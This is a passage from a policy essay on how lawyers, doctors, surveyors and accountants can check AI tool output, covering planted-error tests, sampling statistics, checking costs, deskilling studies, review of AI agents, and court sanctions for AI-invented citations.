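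*AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment with 373 participants in which three other forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, warns that such measures can even worsen automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who start dismissing prompts without reading them when they see too many.

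### Planted errors in live work

Airport security tests screeners' attention without relying on a course or a prompt. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. After a screener flags or misses one, the software shows that it was a test. Screeners see few real weapons, so the inserted images give them practice and give the airport a record of how many they catch.

No published trial seems to have tried this with AI output in a law firm or a clinic. The nearest evidence is the control-room experiment, where students who had only been warned overlooked 80% of the first faults that came without an alarm and 22% of the second. Experiencing one failure during the test helped about as much as the earlier practice. But it did not clearly help students catch the wrong diagnosis that came next, and the whole test lasted 100 minutes. It is still unclear how long the effect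 of a planted error lasts and whether it makes people reject more correct output.

Planted errors would also let a firm estimate how many real errors it misses:

real errors present ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose a law firm plants 50 misquotations in AI drafts over a year and its lawyers catch 40 of them, or 80%. If they also catch 80 real misquotations, there were probably about 100, and about 20 got through. With only 50 planted errors, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, so the firm should plant copies of mistakes its tool has made.

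The method is much less precise for one person. A lawyer who receives one planted error a month and catches nine of 12 could have a true catch rate between 47% and 91%. A firm could fairly use the results to learn which kinds of error its lawyers overlook, but not to rank the lawyers.

The firm would need to tell lawyers which errors it had planted as soon as they had dealt with them. If the tool misquotes one source in 200 and the firm corrupts another one in 50, lawyers will see five times as many errors as the tool makes. If they attribute all of these to the tool, they might abandon a good one, as people in the hotel experiment gradually moved away from theirs.

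A planted error could also escape. Unlike the false gun on an airport screen, a false quotation sits in a document that somebody intends to file. The firm would need software that logs every planted error and blocks the draft from leaving the firm until someone has removed them all. A judge is unlikely to be sympathetic if a firm files a false quotation that it planted itself. The firm should also not bill clients for the time lawyers spend finding planted errors. It would have to decide whether to plant errors in urgent work, where lawyers are most likely to miss them but a failed block would do the most damage.

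To test whether a radiologist catches AI errors, a clinic could add old, anonymised scans with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI marking to her list, much as airports test baggage screeners. Testing a doctor's review of an AI scribe's notes is harder, because she checks each note against a conversation she remembers. The clinic should not remove an allergy from a real patient's record to see whether she notices. It could send an actor who mentions a penicillin allergy, arrange for the scribe to omit it, and see whether the doctor adds it. This would be realistic but expensive, and each visit would use an appointment that a patient could have had.

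### What a regulator could require

Practice with errors is the easiest of these measures to put in a rule. RICS already requires firms to train surveyors at least yearly, and it could add that the training must include finding mistakes and omissions in output from the tools they use, with feedback. This would still be a competence rule, since competence includes skill acquired through practice. The evidence for such practice is thin, but it is better than the evidence for lectures, and firms already holding yearly training would spend little more on it.

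A regulator could also require professionals to record their own view before they consult AI on certain high-stakes judgements, such as a diagnosis or a valuation. This also falls within competence, because it is part of the care that the work needs. The requirement should not extend to drafting, where the burden would be too great.

Pauses, confidence figures and links to the exact passage differ from training because they are features of a product. A surveyor who rents her software usually can't add them, and they can help a user who knows nothing about how the tool fails. A rule requiring them would be a safety standard for equipment, like a rule that saws must have guards. It may well protect clients better than another hour of training, but regulators would be mistaken to count compliance as evidence that the user is competent.

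Planted errors are too untested to be compulsory. A professional body could begin with volunteers among large firms, which have enough drafts for meaningful results and enough staff to keep the planted false quotations out of court. It should ask them to report how many correct outputs their lawyers rejected as well as how many planted errors they caught. None of the four professions now tests whether its members can spot an AI tool's mistakes, and a trial would at least measure that skill in their actual work.

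## Deciding how much of the output to check

A lawyer will miss errors in documents she never checks, so she or her firm has to decide how many to check. Two professional texts allow people to check only some. In an example from the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of long contracts. She may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller subset by comparing those contracts with their summaries, and found the summaries accurate. The RICS standard requires surveyors to check random samples of automated or high-volume output. Neither text gives a sample size, although the size determines how much an error-free sample shows about the rest of the output.

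### What a clean sample proves

If a tool gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A lawyer who reads 50 contracts and finds all 50 summaries accurate can be 95% confident only that the tool's error rate is below about 5.8%. A tool with that error rate would still get all 50 right about 5% of the time (0.942⁵⁰). Ruling out lower rates takes many more accurate summaries.

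| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the number of clean outputs gives a good approximation. For 50 outputs, it gives 6%.

If the lawyer has 400 contracts, tests the summaries of 50 and finds no errors, she still can't rule out 21 wrong summaries among the other 350. That may be tolerable if she wants a rough picture of a client's suppliers, but not if one missed clause could stop a merger.

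If she finds one wrong summary among 59, the tool's true error rate could be as high as 7.8%. To rule out a 5% error rate while allowing for one error, she needs to read 93 summaries. She should choose between the two tests before she starts. If she plans to read 59 and continues to 93 only because she found an error, her chance of clearing a tool that is wrong 5% of the time rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

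These figures include only the errors she notices. If she overlooks half of them, 59 apparently clean summaries rule out an error rate of about 10%, not 5%. Someone who reads each summary for false statements, and doesn't think to look for missing clauses, could approve a tool that leaves something important out of every summary.

Knowing how the tool fails also helps her choose what to read. Imagine 1,000 contracts, of which 50 have handwritten amendments, and a tool that misses half of those amendments and makes no other mistakes. A random sample of 59 contracts would contain none of the 25 errors about 21% of the time. If she suspects that the tool misses amendments and checks ten amended contracts at random, the chance of finding no errors is below one in 1,000. She still needs the random sample of all the contracts, because it's her only protection against failures she hasn't been told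 about.

### Samples of high-volume work

A surveying firm that samples its output every month has usually sent the valuations out before it checks any of them. If it issues 2,000 automated valuations a month and 1% are wrong, 20 clients get a wrong figure. A monthly sample of 20 valuations will contain none of those errors about 82% of the time.

The firm checks one valuation in 100, so on average it catches one of every 100 wrong valuations, whether errors are common or rare. The firm can therefore learn from sampling that its tool has a problem, but sampling does very little for the individual client. Pullinger and Rowlands nevertheless write that firms remain accountable for each output.

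The firm could set its sample size by deciding how quickly it wants to discover a serious fault. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a monthly sample of 20 would miss the problem 36% of the time, and a sample of 59 only 5% of the time. The RICS standard doesn't specify what to do when a sample contains an error. The firm should correct that valuation, but it should also work out what kind of property caused the error and check every recent valuation of that kind.

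### When a test expires

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, so a sample supports conclusions only about the version of the tool and the kind of document tested. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, *p* may rise or fall, and the old results can't show which. It may also change with a new kind of document, so a lawyer who tested her tool on office leases can't rely on those results for farm tenancies. The State Bar of California gives updates and model changes as the reason lawyers must reassess a system periodically.

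A vendor may update its product every month, and repeating the full test each time is slow. If reading a contract and comparing it with its summary takes 25 minutes, 59 contracts take about 25 hours. A lawyer can shorten later tests by keeping the 59 contracts with a list of what each summary should contain. After an update, she runs the tool on them again and compares the new summaries with her lists, which might take three minutes each, or about three hours in all. She should replace some of the contracts with recent ones each time, or the test will gradually stop resembling her work.

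### What a check costs

Full checking can use up nearly all the time a tool saves. Say a lawyer takes 30 minutes to summarise a contract herself. With the tool, she spends one minute running it and 25 minutes checking the result, so she saves four minutes, or 13%. If she checks only one contract in ten, she averages three and a half minutes per contract and saves 88% of her time, but she accepts whatever errors are in the other nine.

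Whether she should accept them depends on how much harm they do. In purely financial terms, a check is worth making if:

error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

The table assumes that her time costs $4 a minute and that each check catches 90% of the errors it is meant to find. The last two columns give the least an error must cost for the check to pay for itself.

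| Question | Minutes | Cost of check | If 2% of outputs are wrong | If 0.2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this case exist? | 1 | $4 | $220 | $2,200 |
| Does the case support this sentence? | 10 | $40 | $2,200 | $22,000 |
| Does this summary leave anything out? | 25 | $100 | $5,600 | $56,000 |

Checking that a case exists takes so little time that lawyers hardly ever have an excuse for skipping it. Checking a contract summary for omissions takes the longest, because the summary doesn't show where to look and the lawyer has to read the whole contract. This helps explain why lawyers who do check tend to catch invented cases and miss subtler errors.

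The cost of an error includes the client's loss, so a firm that counts only its own loss will check too little. Fixed duties also apply regardless of the calculation. From January 2027, for example, a California lawyer must verify every citation in a court filing.

If the lawyer knows where the tool tends to fail, she can do a cheaper check. Suppose 40% of its errors concern termination clauses. She can read just those clauses in perhaps three minutes a contract. At the same 90% catch rate, this $12 check pays for itself once an error costs about $1,700, while reading everything pays for itself only once an error costs about $5,600. The shorter check misses almost two-thirds of the errors, so it suits contracts she would otherwise not check, but it is a poor substitute for reading an important contract in full.

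### Why better tools are harder to check

As a tool improves, the person checking it finds fewer errors for the same effort. A lawyer who spends ten minutes checking each citation and catches 90% of the wrong ones needs an average of 3.7 hours to catch one error if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and 37 hours if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Most people would find it hard to stay alert through a working week of correct citations. In the control-room experiment, 80% of the students who had only been warned about missed alarms overlooked the first one, after the aid had handled nine faults correctly.

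If her catch rate falls to 50%, she will spend 67 hours checking for each error she catches. Her clients may still be better off. Out of 1,000 citations, the old tool gets 50 wrong and she misses five of them, while the new one gets five wrong and she misses two or three. But her checking used to remove 45 errors and now removes two or three, so her clients depend almost entirely on the tool's accuracy.

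That would be a reasonable trade-off if the work stayed the same, but a firm that trusts its tool more is likely to give it more serious work, where two or three errors could do more damage than five did before. The remaining errors may also be the hardest for people to see.

### Loss of skill

Checking also requires much of the same skill as doing the work unaided, and people may lose that skill if a tool does the work for them. The FRC lists the erosion of human knowledge and expertise among the risks to audit firms. Direct evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

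Sánchez searched for direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and found only one study. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

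A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
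| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose significantly while the AI was on. More than half of the gain remained afterwards, probably because the doctors with the lowest starting rates did a smaller share of the later examinations. The three lowest performed 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. Once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors, the remaining gain disappeared, so the AI helped these doctors only while they were using it.

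The trial can't rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. There is also some evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the later work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI.

These studies give a regulator reason to watch for skill loss but not to assume it. They also concern a visual skill, and a lawyer's ability to notice a missing argument might last longer or fade faster. A firm could check for skill loss by having each lawyer summarise one contract in 20 unaided and comparing the results over time, which would also keep the lawyers in practice.

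### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent can do more work in an afternoon than its user could repeat in a week. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can do by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

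An agent with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours fails half of the time on jobs that take a professional 27 hours. A professional who gives it such a job can't skip the review, but redoing the work herself would take more than three working days.

Most of these tasks involve software, and their instructions are clearer than those in most professional work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. The length of the horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found the doubling time robust, but calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that margin applies to the November figure, the horizon is between 12 and 62 hours, and even 12 hours of work is too much for a reviewer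 to repeat routinely.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is far wider. Naam compares a 27-hour horizon extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If a client's files resemble that internal work more than a benchmark, an agent will fail at long jobs more often than METR's figures suggest, so its user has more reason to check those jobs.

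Checking a sample of the output isn't enough when later steps depend on earlier ones. It works for 1,000 contract summaries because each is a separate short task, so a lawyer can check some and draw conclusions about the rest. METR reserves its long time horizons for work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a job has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about 18% of jobs will contain at least one mistake. If only one step is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

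### What the guidance asks of reviewers

Under the State Bar of California's guidance, lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", and must oversee more autonomous systems more closely. This is reasonable, but an agent may make hundreds of small decisions in one job, and the guidance doesn't specify which of them a lawyer has to see.

Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, points out that a lawyer who checks only the final document may miss errors in steps she never saw, while one who retraces every step does the job again by hand. Stephens, who works for a legal technology company and so has an interest in lighter rules, was criticising the first version of California's proposed comment on competence, which covered "any output generated by the technology". The narrower June revision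 makes the duty manageable, but it would not lead a lawyer to discover that an agent had skipped half of the client's documents.

Accounting bodies recognise the same difficulty. Buttery writes that emerging technologies now operate at a scale and speed that challenge human oversight. According to CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), AI's risks are more likely to materialise at scale, at speed or with limited oversight, and agents often involve all three.

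The FRC's answer is the most workable: a person may review an agent's actions or outputs "at specific control points". Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* also treats human review as one of four safeguards, alongside system design, certification and staff education. A firm can therefore make up for limited review with extensive testing, but only if the tests include jobs as long as the agent's real ones.

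An accountant might have an AI agent prepare a small company's annual accounts from 3,000 transactions. Doing the job herself would take 27 hours, and she has three hours to review the agent's work.

| Control point | What she checks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Its plan, especially what it will do with entries it can't match | 15 |
| After it sorts the transactions | The 40 largest, and a random 59 of the rest | 99 |
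| After it reconciles the books | The closing balance against the bank's own statement, and that all 3,000 transactions are still there | 20 |
| Before it submits anything | The finished accounts, compared with last year's | 45 |

She checks the sorting before the agent builds on it, so a mistake there can't spread to the tax calculation. Counting the transactions would expose a deleted entry. She compares the balance with the bank's statement rather than the agent's report of it, because the report may repeat the agent's mistake.

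Three hours is enough here because accounts contain totals that outside records can confirm. A 27-hour piece of legal research has nothing comparable, so a lawyer would do better to give the agent one question at a time and check each answer before asking the next. If checking an answer properly takes as long as researching the question, she may as well do the research herself.

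## Enforcing the duty

A court or regulator usually learns how well a professional checked AI output only after an error has got through. In litigation, opposing lawyers often find the error. In May 2025, lawyers for an Alabama prisoner looked up five citations in two motions from the other side and found that none matched a real decision on the point. The judge also searched for them, found nothing, and gave the lawyers responsible three days to explain. They admitted that the citations came from ChatGPT.

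Opposing lawyers don't always notice fake citations. In a California immigration case, the government's lawyers answered a brief without noticing that two of the cases it cited did not exist. A lawyer on the side that filed the brief discovered the problem while preparing for the hearing.

The court then asks the lawyer for an explanation. After that, it can criticise the lawyer publicly, order them to pay money, strike out the filing, remove them from the case or refer the matter to a professional regulator, which can restrict or end their right to practise.

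### What the lawyers knew

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior English judges in the High Court of Justice dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim for temporary housing. She denied using AI for research and said she knew it was unreliable. The evening before the hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, but they chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were open questions about her training.

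The second case, *Al-Haroun*, was an £89.4 million claim against a bank. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 citations put to the court, 18 did not exist, and one of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The judges accepted that the solicitor did not know the citations were false, so he was not in contempt, which requires a person to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief in it. They still referred him to his regulator for failing to check the research.

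The judges said lawyers have a duty to check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, whether they used the tool themselves or relied on somebody who did. They called this checking the "critical safeguard" and disagreed with a tax tribunal's suggestion of asking the tool not to answer when it is unsure, which they did not think would materially reduce the risk.

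In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama gave three lawyers the same penalty, although only one had known about the use of AI. That lawyer, a partner, had added the ChatGPT citations to a colleague's drafts, knowing that his firm required written permission and full checks for such research. The colleague who signed and filed the motions did not know that the partner had used AI, and neither did the head of their group. All three also had to send the ruling to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case.

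Manasco could not rely on Rule 11, as the Delaware court had, because it does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence. It was also unclear whether Alabama's rule on candour covered statements that a lawyer didn't know were false. She therefore used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that the partner's disregard for repeated warnings met this standard, as did the other two lawyers' failure to make any effort to check. Not knowing about the AI did not help them, even though the test depended on state of mind.

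The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the immigration case, answers the question most directly. The firm prohibited AI and left its legal arguments to law graduates not yet licensed. No licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The court wrote that, except on questions of honesty, it was "ultimately irrelevant" to discipline whether anyone had used AI or knew that it makes mistakes. Lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false statement of law, however it got into the draft.

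Most of the penalty in that case was for the lawyers' conduct afterwards. They called the invented cases typographical errors and offered real ones that did not support their argument. At the hearing, one of them denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court indicated that prompt disclosure might have reduced the penalty. In October, the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) extended one lawyer's suspension to the immigration courts, which was serious because the lawyer's firm mainly does immigration work.

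| Who | Knew that AI was the source? | Checked the citations? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrister, *Ayinde* | Denied using AI | No | £2,000 in costs; referral to her regulator |
| Solicitor, *Al-Haroun* | No | No | Referral to his regulator |
| Partner, *Johnson* | Yes | No | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| Two colleagues, *Johnson* | No | No | The same |
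| Two lawyers, *LNU* | Claimed not to | No | Six-month suspension and a monetary sanction |

The courts in these cases punished lawyers for failing to check and for being dishonest about it, rather than for not understanding the tool. Knowledge of the tool mainly affected how badly the courts thought of the lawyer. The partner's knowledge made his conduct look worse, but in the case mentioned earlier, the court treated ignorance as aggravating too. A lawyer therefore has little to gain from claiming either knowledge or ignorance.

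Ignorance of how AI tools fail has helped people who are not practising lawyers. Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases, the best known of its kind, includes the case of Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who thought Google's Bard was a "super-charged search engine" and gave his own lawyer three invented cases. The judge did not sanction Cohen, partly because Cohen could expect his lawyer to check them.

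Courts have also seen many knowledgeable people make these mistakes. The High Court of Justice describes a Minnesota case about deepfakes in which an expert on the dangers of AI used AI to help draft a report, then submitted it with citations to non-existent academic articles.

Two state supreme courts considered cases involving invented citations in late 2026. On 24 November, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. A federal court had told her to produce four cases that her opponent couldn't find. She sent 1,395 pages that did not include them, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked her. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) also describes serious neglect of other clients, one of whom won $625,000 from her, so the suspension is a poor guide to the penalty for fake citations alone.

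On 4 December, Nebraska's court referred a lawyer for discipline over two fictitious cases in a brief. She denied using AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the court considered the duty to verify the same whether or not AI had produced them. A practical advantage of a duty to check is that nobody has to prove what software a lawyer used.

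### What the case count shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The most recent split between lawyers and self-represented people covers only the United States. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 587 (39%) named a lawyer, about 20 named neither group, and the remaining entries, roughly 59%, named people representing themselves. The split was similar in June, when the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60% self-represented people and 40% lawyers.

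Most of these people owe no professional duty of competence, so the total greatly overstates how often professionals have broken one. Even the 587 entries are court cases, not lawyers, and some lawyers appear in more than one.

The count grew quickly at first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put it at 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. But the count can grow without lawyers becoming more careless. If 100,000 AI-assisted briefs led to 200 rulings in one year and 300,000 led to 400 the next, the number of rulings would double even though the rate per brief fell by a third.

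AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer found and corrected an AI tool's mistakes.

In the Alabama case, the lawyers' firm, Butler Snow, paid another firm to examine their group's earlier work. According to *Johnson v. Dunn*, 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated or irrelevant authority. That is reassuring about the group, but it doesn't provide an error rate for AI-assisted work, because the group may have used AI in very few of those filings.

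The count began to fall in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had logged 117 in the fourth when Robert wrote. He largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, improvements to the products have helped clients and courts more than anything lawyers learned about them.

Other explanations are possible. Rulings come long after filings. The Delaware lawyer filed his brief in January, and the court fined him in November. The latest figures therefore partly reflect older tools and habits, and Charlotin may still find more cases from recent months. Judges may also now be less inclined to write about an error they have seen many times.

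The mix of errors may also be changing. The Ninth Circuit warned that inaccurate accounts of real cases could be more dangerous than invented ones. If AI tools stopped inventing cases but kept misdescribing real ones, the count would fall, but briefs wouldn't be much more reliable. Charlotin's database mostly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that no one noticed.

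### Whether penalties deter

Manasco rejected fines as too weak, writing that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But like the raw count, those cases include the lawyers whom fines failed to deter and leave out any who read about a fine and started checking.

There is a better argument for her conclusion. A lawyer who cares only about money will check a brief if:

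chance of a penalty for not checking × size of the penalty > cost of checking

Checking a brief with 30 citations takes five hours at ten minutes each, which costs $1,200 at $240 an hour. If skipping the check leads to a penalty once in 200 briefs, the penalty has to exceed $240,000 for checking to save the lawyer money. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported sanctions of $3,000 from a federal court in Delaware. At the same rate, that penalty would average $15 a brief. A six-month suspension would cost $240,000 in fees, the break-even amount, for a lawyer who would otherwise have billed 1,000 hours in that time.

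Few lawyers make this calculation, and most would check citations for reasons other than money. But the formula shows why heavier penalties may not deter the lawyers they are meant for. A lawyer who is confident that the citations are real puts the chance of a penalty at zero, so a larger penalty doesn't change the result of the calculation. Knowing how the tool fails could raise that estimate, which is a good reason to keep teaching lawyers about its failures even though courts don't require this knowledge as a separate duty.

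Penalties are also hard to predict. According to the law firm Steptoe, in June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations, and barred two of them from her district for two years. A lawyer can't tell from the published rulings whether a similar mistake would mean losing a few thousand dollars or half a year's work.

### Courses, certificates and Senate Bill 574

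Some states required lawyers to take technology courses before most of these cases arose. Florida began requiring three hours every three years in 2017, and North Carolina began requiring one hour a year in 2019. In 2023, New York began requiring one hour every two years on cybersecurity and data protection. As first adopted, none of these rules required lawyers to study AI. No published study seems to have tested whether lawyers in these states file fewer invented citations than lawyers elsewhere. One hour a year is also far less than the 20 hours of training that the doctors in Pakistan had completed.

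Some lawyers take a course after they are caught. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that a lawyer told the Tenth Circuit she had completed a course on the ethics of AI. The court welcomed her willingness to improve but still called her failure to check reckless. A course makes sense for someone who didn't know the tool could invent cases. It would have been little help to the Alabama partner, who knew the risk, or to his colleagues, who didn't know they were handling AI output.

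A lawyer in Victoria, Australia, gave a court a list of authorities from an AI feature in his legal practice software without checking it. The regulator barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years, as Charlotin records. Supervision addresses the fault more directly than a course would, because a supervisor can see whether he opens the cases.

Certificates are meant to prompt lawyers to check their citations when they file. *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs* (adversecounsel, 2026) reports that, for two years, the lawyers in the Ninth Circuit case and everyone at their firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used generative AI, name any tool they used, and certify that the signing lawyer has verified the citations. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a milder certificate for everyone.

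A lawyer who signs a brief already implies that she has reviewed it, so a certificate saying so adds no new duty to check. It does make carelessness riskier, because a lawyer who signs it without checking has made a false statement about her own conduct. It is less clear that certificates make people check. In Skitka's flight simulator study, placing the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no significant effect, and a lawyer who signs the same certificate every week may stop reading it.

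A certificate's wording also determines which errors it covers. As adversecounsel describes it, the Ninth Circuit's certificate covers whether citations and quotations "refer to existing authority". The Delaware lawyer could truthfully have signed that about *Perconti*, which exists, but he would still have broken the underlying rule.

A certificate that no one used AI is even harder to sign honestly, because people can use AI without noticing. In November 2026, a senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. A certificate that somebody has read every cited decision avoids this problem, because it applies however the decision was found.

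California's legislators removed the words "read and" from the citation duty in Senate Bill 574, which takes effect in January 2027, but the change may make little difference. A California appeal court had already written in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) that a filing should contain no citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The Ninth Circuit relied on that passage when it suspended the two immigration lawyers. A lawyer who only confirms that a case exists might satisfy the new statute and still face discipline for incompetence.

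### Medicine, accounting and the Deloitte refund

Medicine and accounting do not seem to have a public record of AI-related discipline comparable to Charlotin's database. This is only weak evidence that doctors and accountants use AI more carefully than lawyers, because mistakes in court filings are easier to discover. Most filings are public, opponents have a strong incentive to discredit them, and anyone with access to a law library can check a citation. A patient's record is private, and the patient may never read it.

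If the patient with the penicillin allergy reacts badly to amoxicillin, an investigator will find a note that doesn't mention the allergy. The omission will look like ordinary poor record-keeping unless someone knows that an AI scribe drafted the note and has kept the recording. The medical board could still discipline the doctor for an inadequate record, just as the Nebraska court could act without knowing where the citations came from. But neither the board nor the vendor would learn that the scribe leaves out allergies, so other doctors would keep using it without a warning.

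A weak professional judgement is harder still to punish, because competent people can disagree about it. Two Dutch tax appeals from 2024 in Charlotin's database involved work similar to that of accountants and surveyors. In one, the taxpayer's side argued for a lower tax using ChatGPT's list of ten cars supposedly comparable to a Ferrari 812 Superfast. In the other, the representative disputed a property valuation using ChatGPT's statements but didn't tell the court what he had asked it. The courts gave the material no weight and criticised its use, but imposed no formal sanction. An accountant who put a similar list in a private file might never be criticised at all.

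An auditor's poor judgement may come to light only if the company later fails or a regulator happens to inspect the file. By then the auditor can often point to a written reason for the decision, and an inspector would have trouble showing that the auditor accepted an AI tool's suggestion without thinking.

The best-known case outside the courts involved Deloitte, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, it delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. A University of Sydney academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The department maintained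 that the recommendations had not changed.

The refund was a commercial settlement, so nobody had to decide what the consultants knew about the tool or which checks they skipped. The client was also lucky that an outside reader knew the field well enough to doubt the references, which brought the error to light. If the references had been real and the analysis poor, he would have had much less to show the department, and Deloitte could have defended the analysis as its professional opinion.

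A partial refund is also a weak incentive, since it doesn't compensate people who were harmed by relying on the work. A court can suspend a careless lawyer, but a client whose consultant is careless can usually only demand money back or hire someone else.

Regulators in these professions can't rely on an opponent to find the errors, so they would have to look for them. RICS could ask a firm for 20 written decisions on AI output, chosen at random, and have a surveyor compare each with the lease or valuation behind it. A medical board would find this harder, but it could ask clinics that use AI scribes to keep a small sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and compare them with the signed notes. Either inspection would test whether anyone had checked the output, and could uncover omissions that no client or patient had complained about.

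## Dividing the duty among user, employer and vendor

Courts that dealt with invented citations in briefs mostly punished the lawyers who signed the briefs. A lawyer who signs a brief may not have chosen the research tool or set the deadline, and she usually can't find out how often the tool is wrong. Her employer controls the tool and much of her workload, and the vendor is best placed to measure the tool's error rate.

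Who can discover a failure depends largely on how rare it is. Suppose an AI scribe writes down the wrong dose of a drug in one note out of 10,000. A doctor who signs 5,000 notes a year will have this error in her notes about once every two years, and if she notices it, she will probably take it for a fluke. A hospital group with 200 such doctors will have about 100 cases a year, and a vendor with 50 such customers will have about 5,000. But the vendor, unlike the doctor, doesn't know what dose the patient mentioned.

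### The case for the user

An error rate doesn't show which output is wrong. Someone has to look at the particular matter to find out, and usually only the user does. A surveyor standing in a flat can see that an AI-drafted description has missed a room. She can also reject the draft before it reaches the client, when correcting it is still very easy.

The lawyer should also be responsible because a professional regulator can suspend her licence but can't suspend a software company, and the client knows whom to complain to. If all responsibility moved to the vendor, the user would have less reason to check the tool's output. If nobody clearly held it, each party could blame another, as the Delaware lawyer tried to do when he pointed to a paralegal's review.

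These are good reasons to make the user check the output, but weaker reasons to expect her to discover how the tool fails, since she sees only her own cases.

### Whether people can oversee the tools

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws and other policy documents on software such as the programs that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some left the final decision to an official's discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. This generally meant that the official could override the software, understood it and weighed other information.

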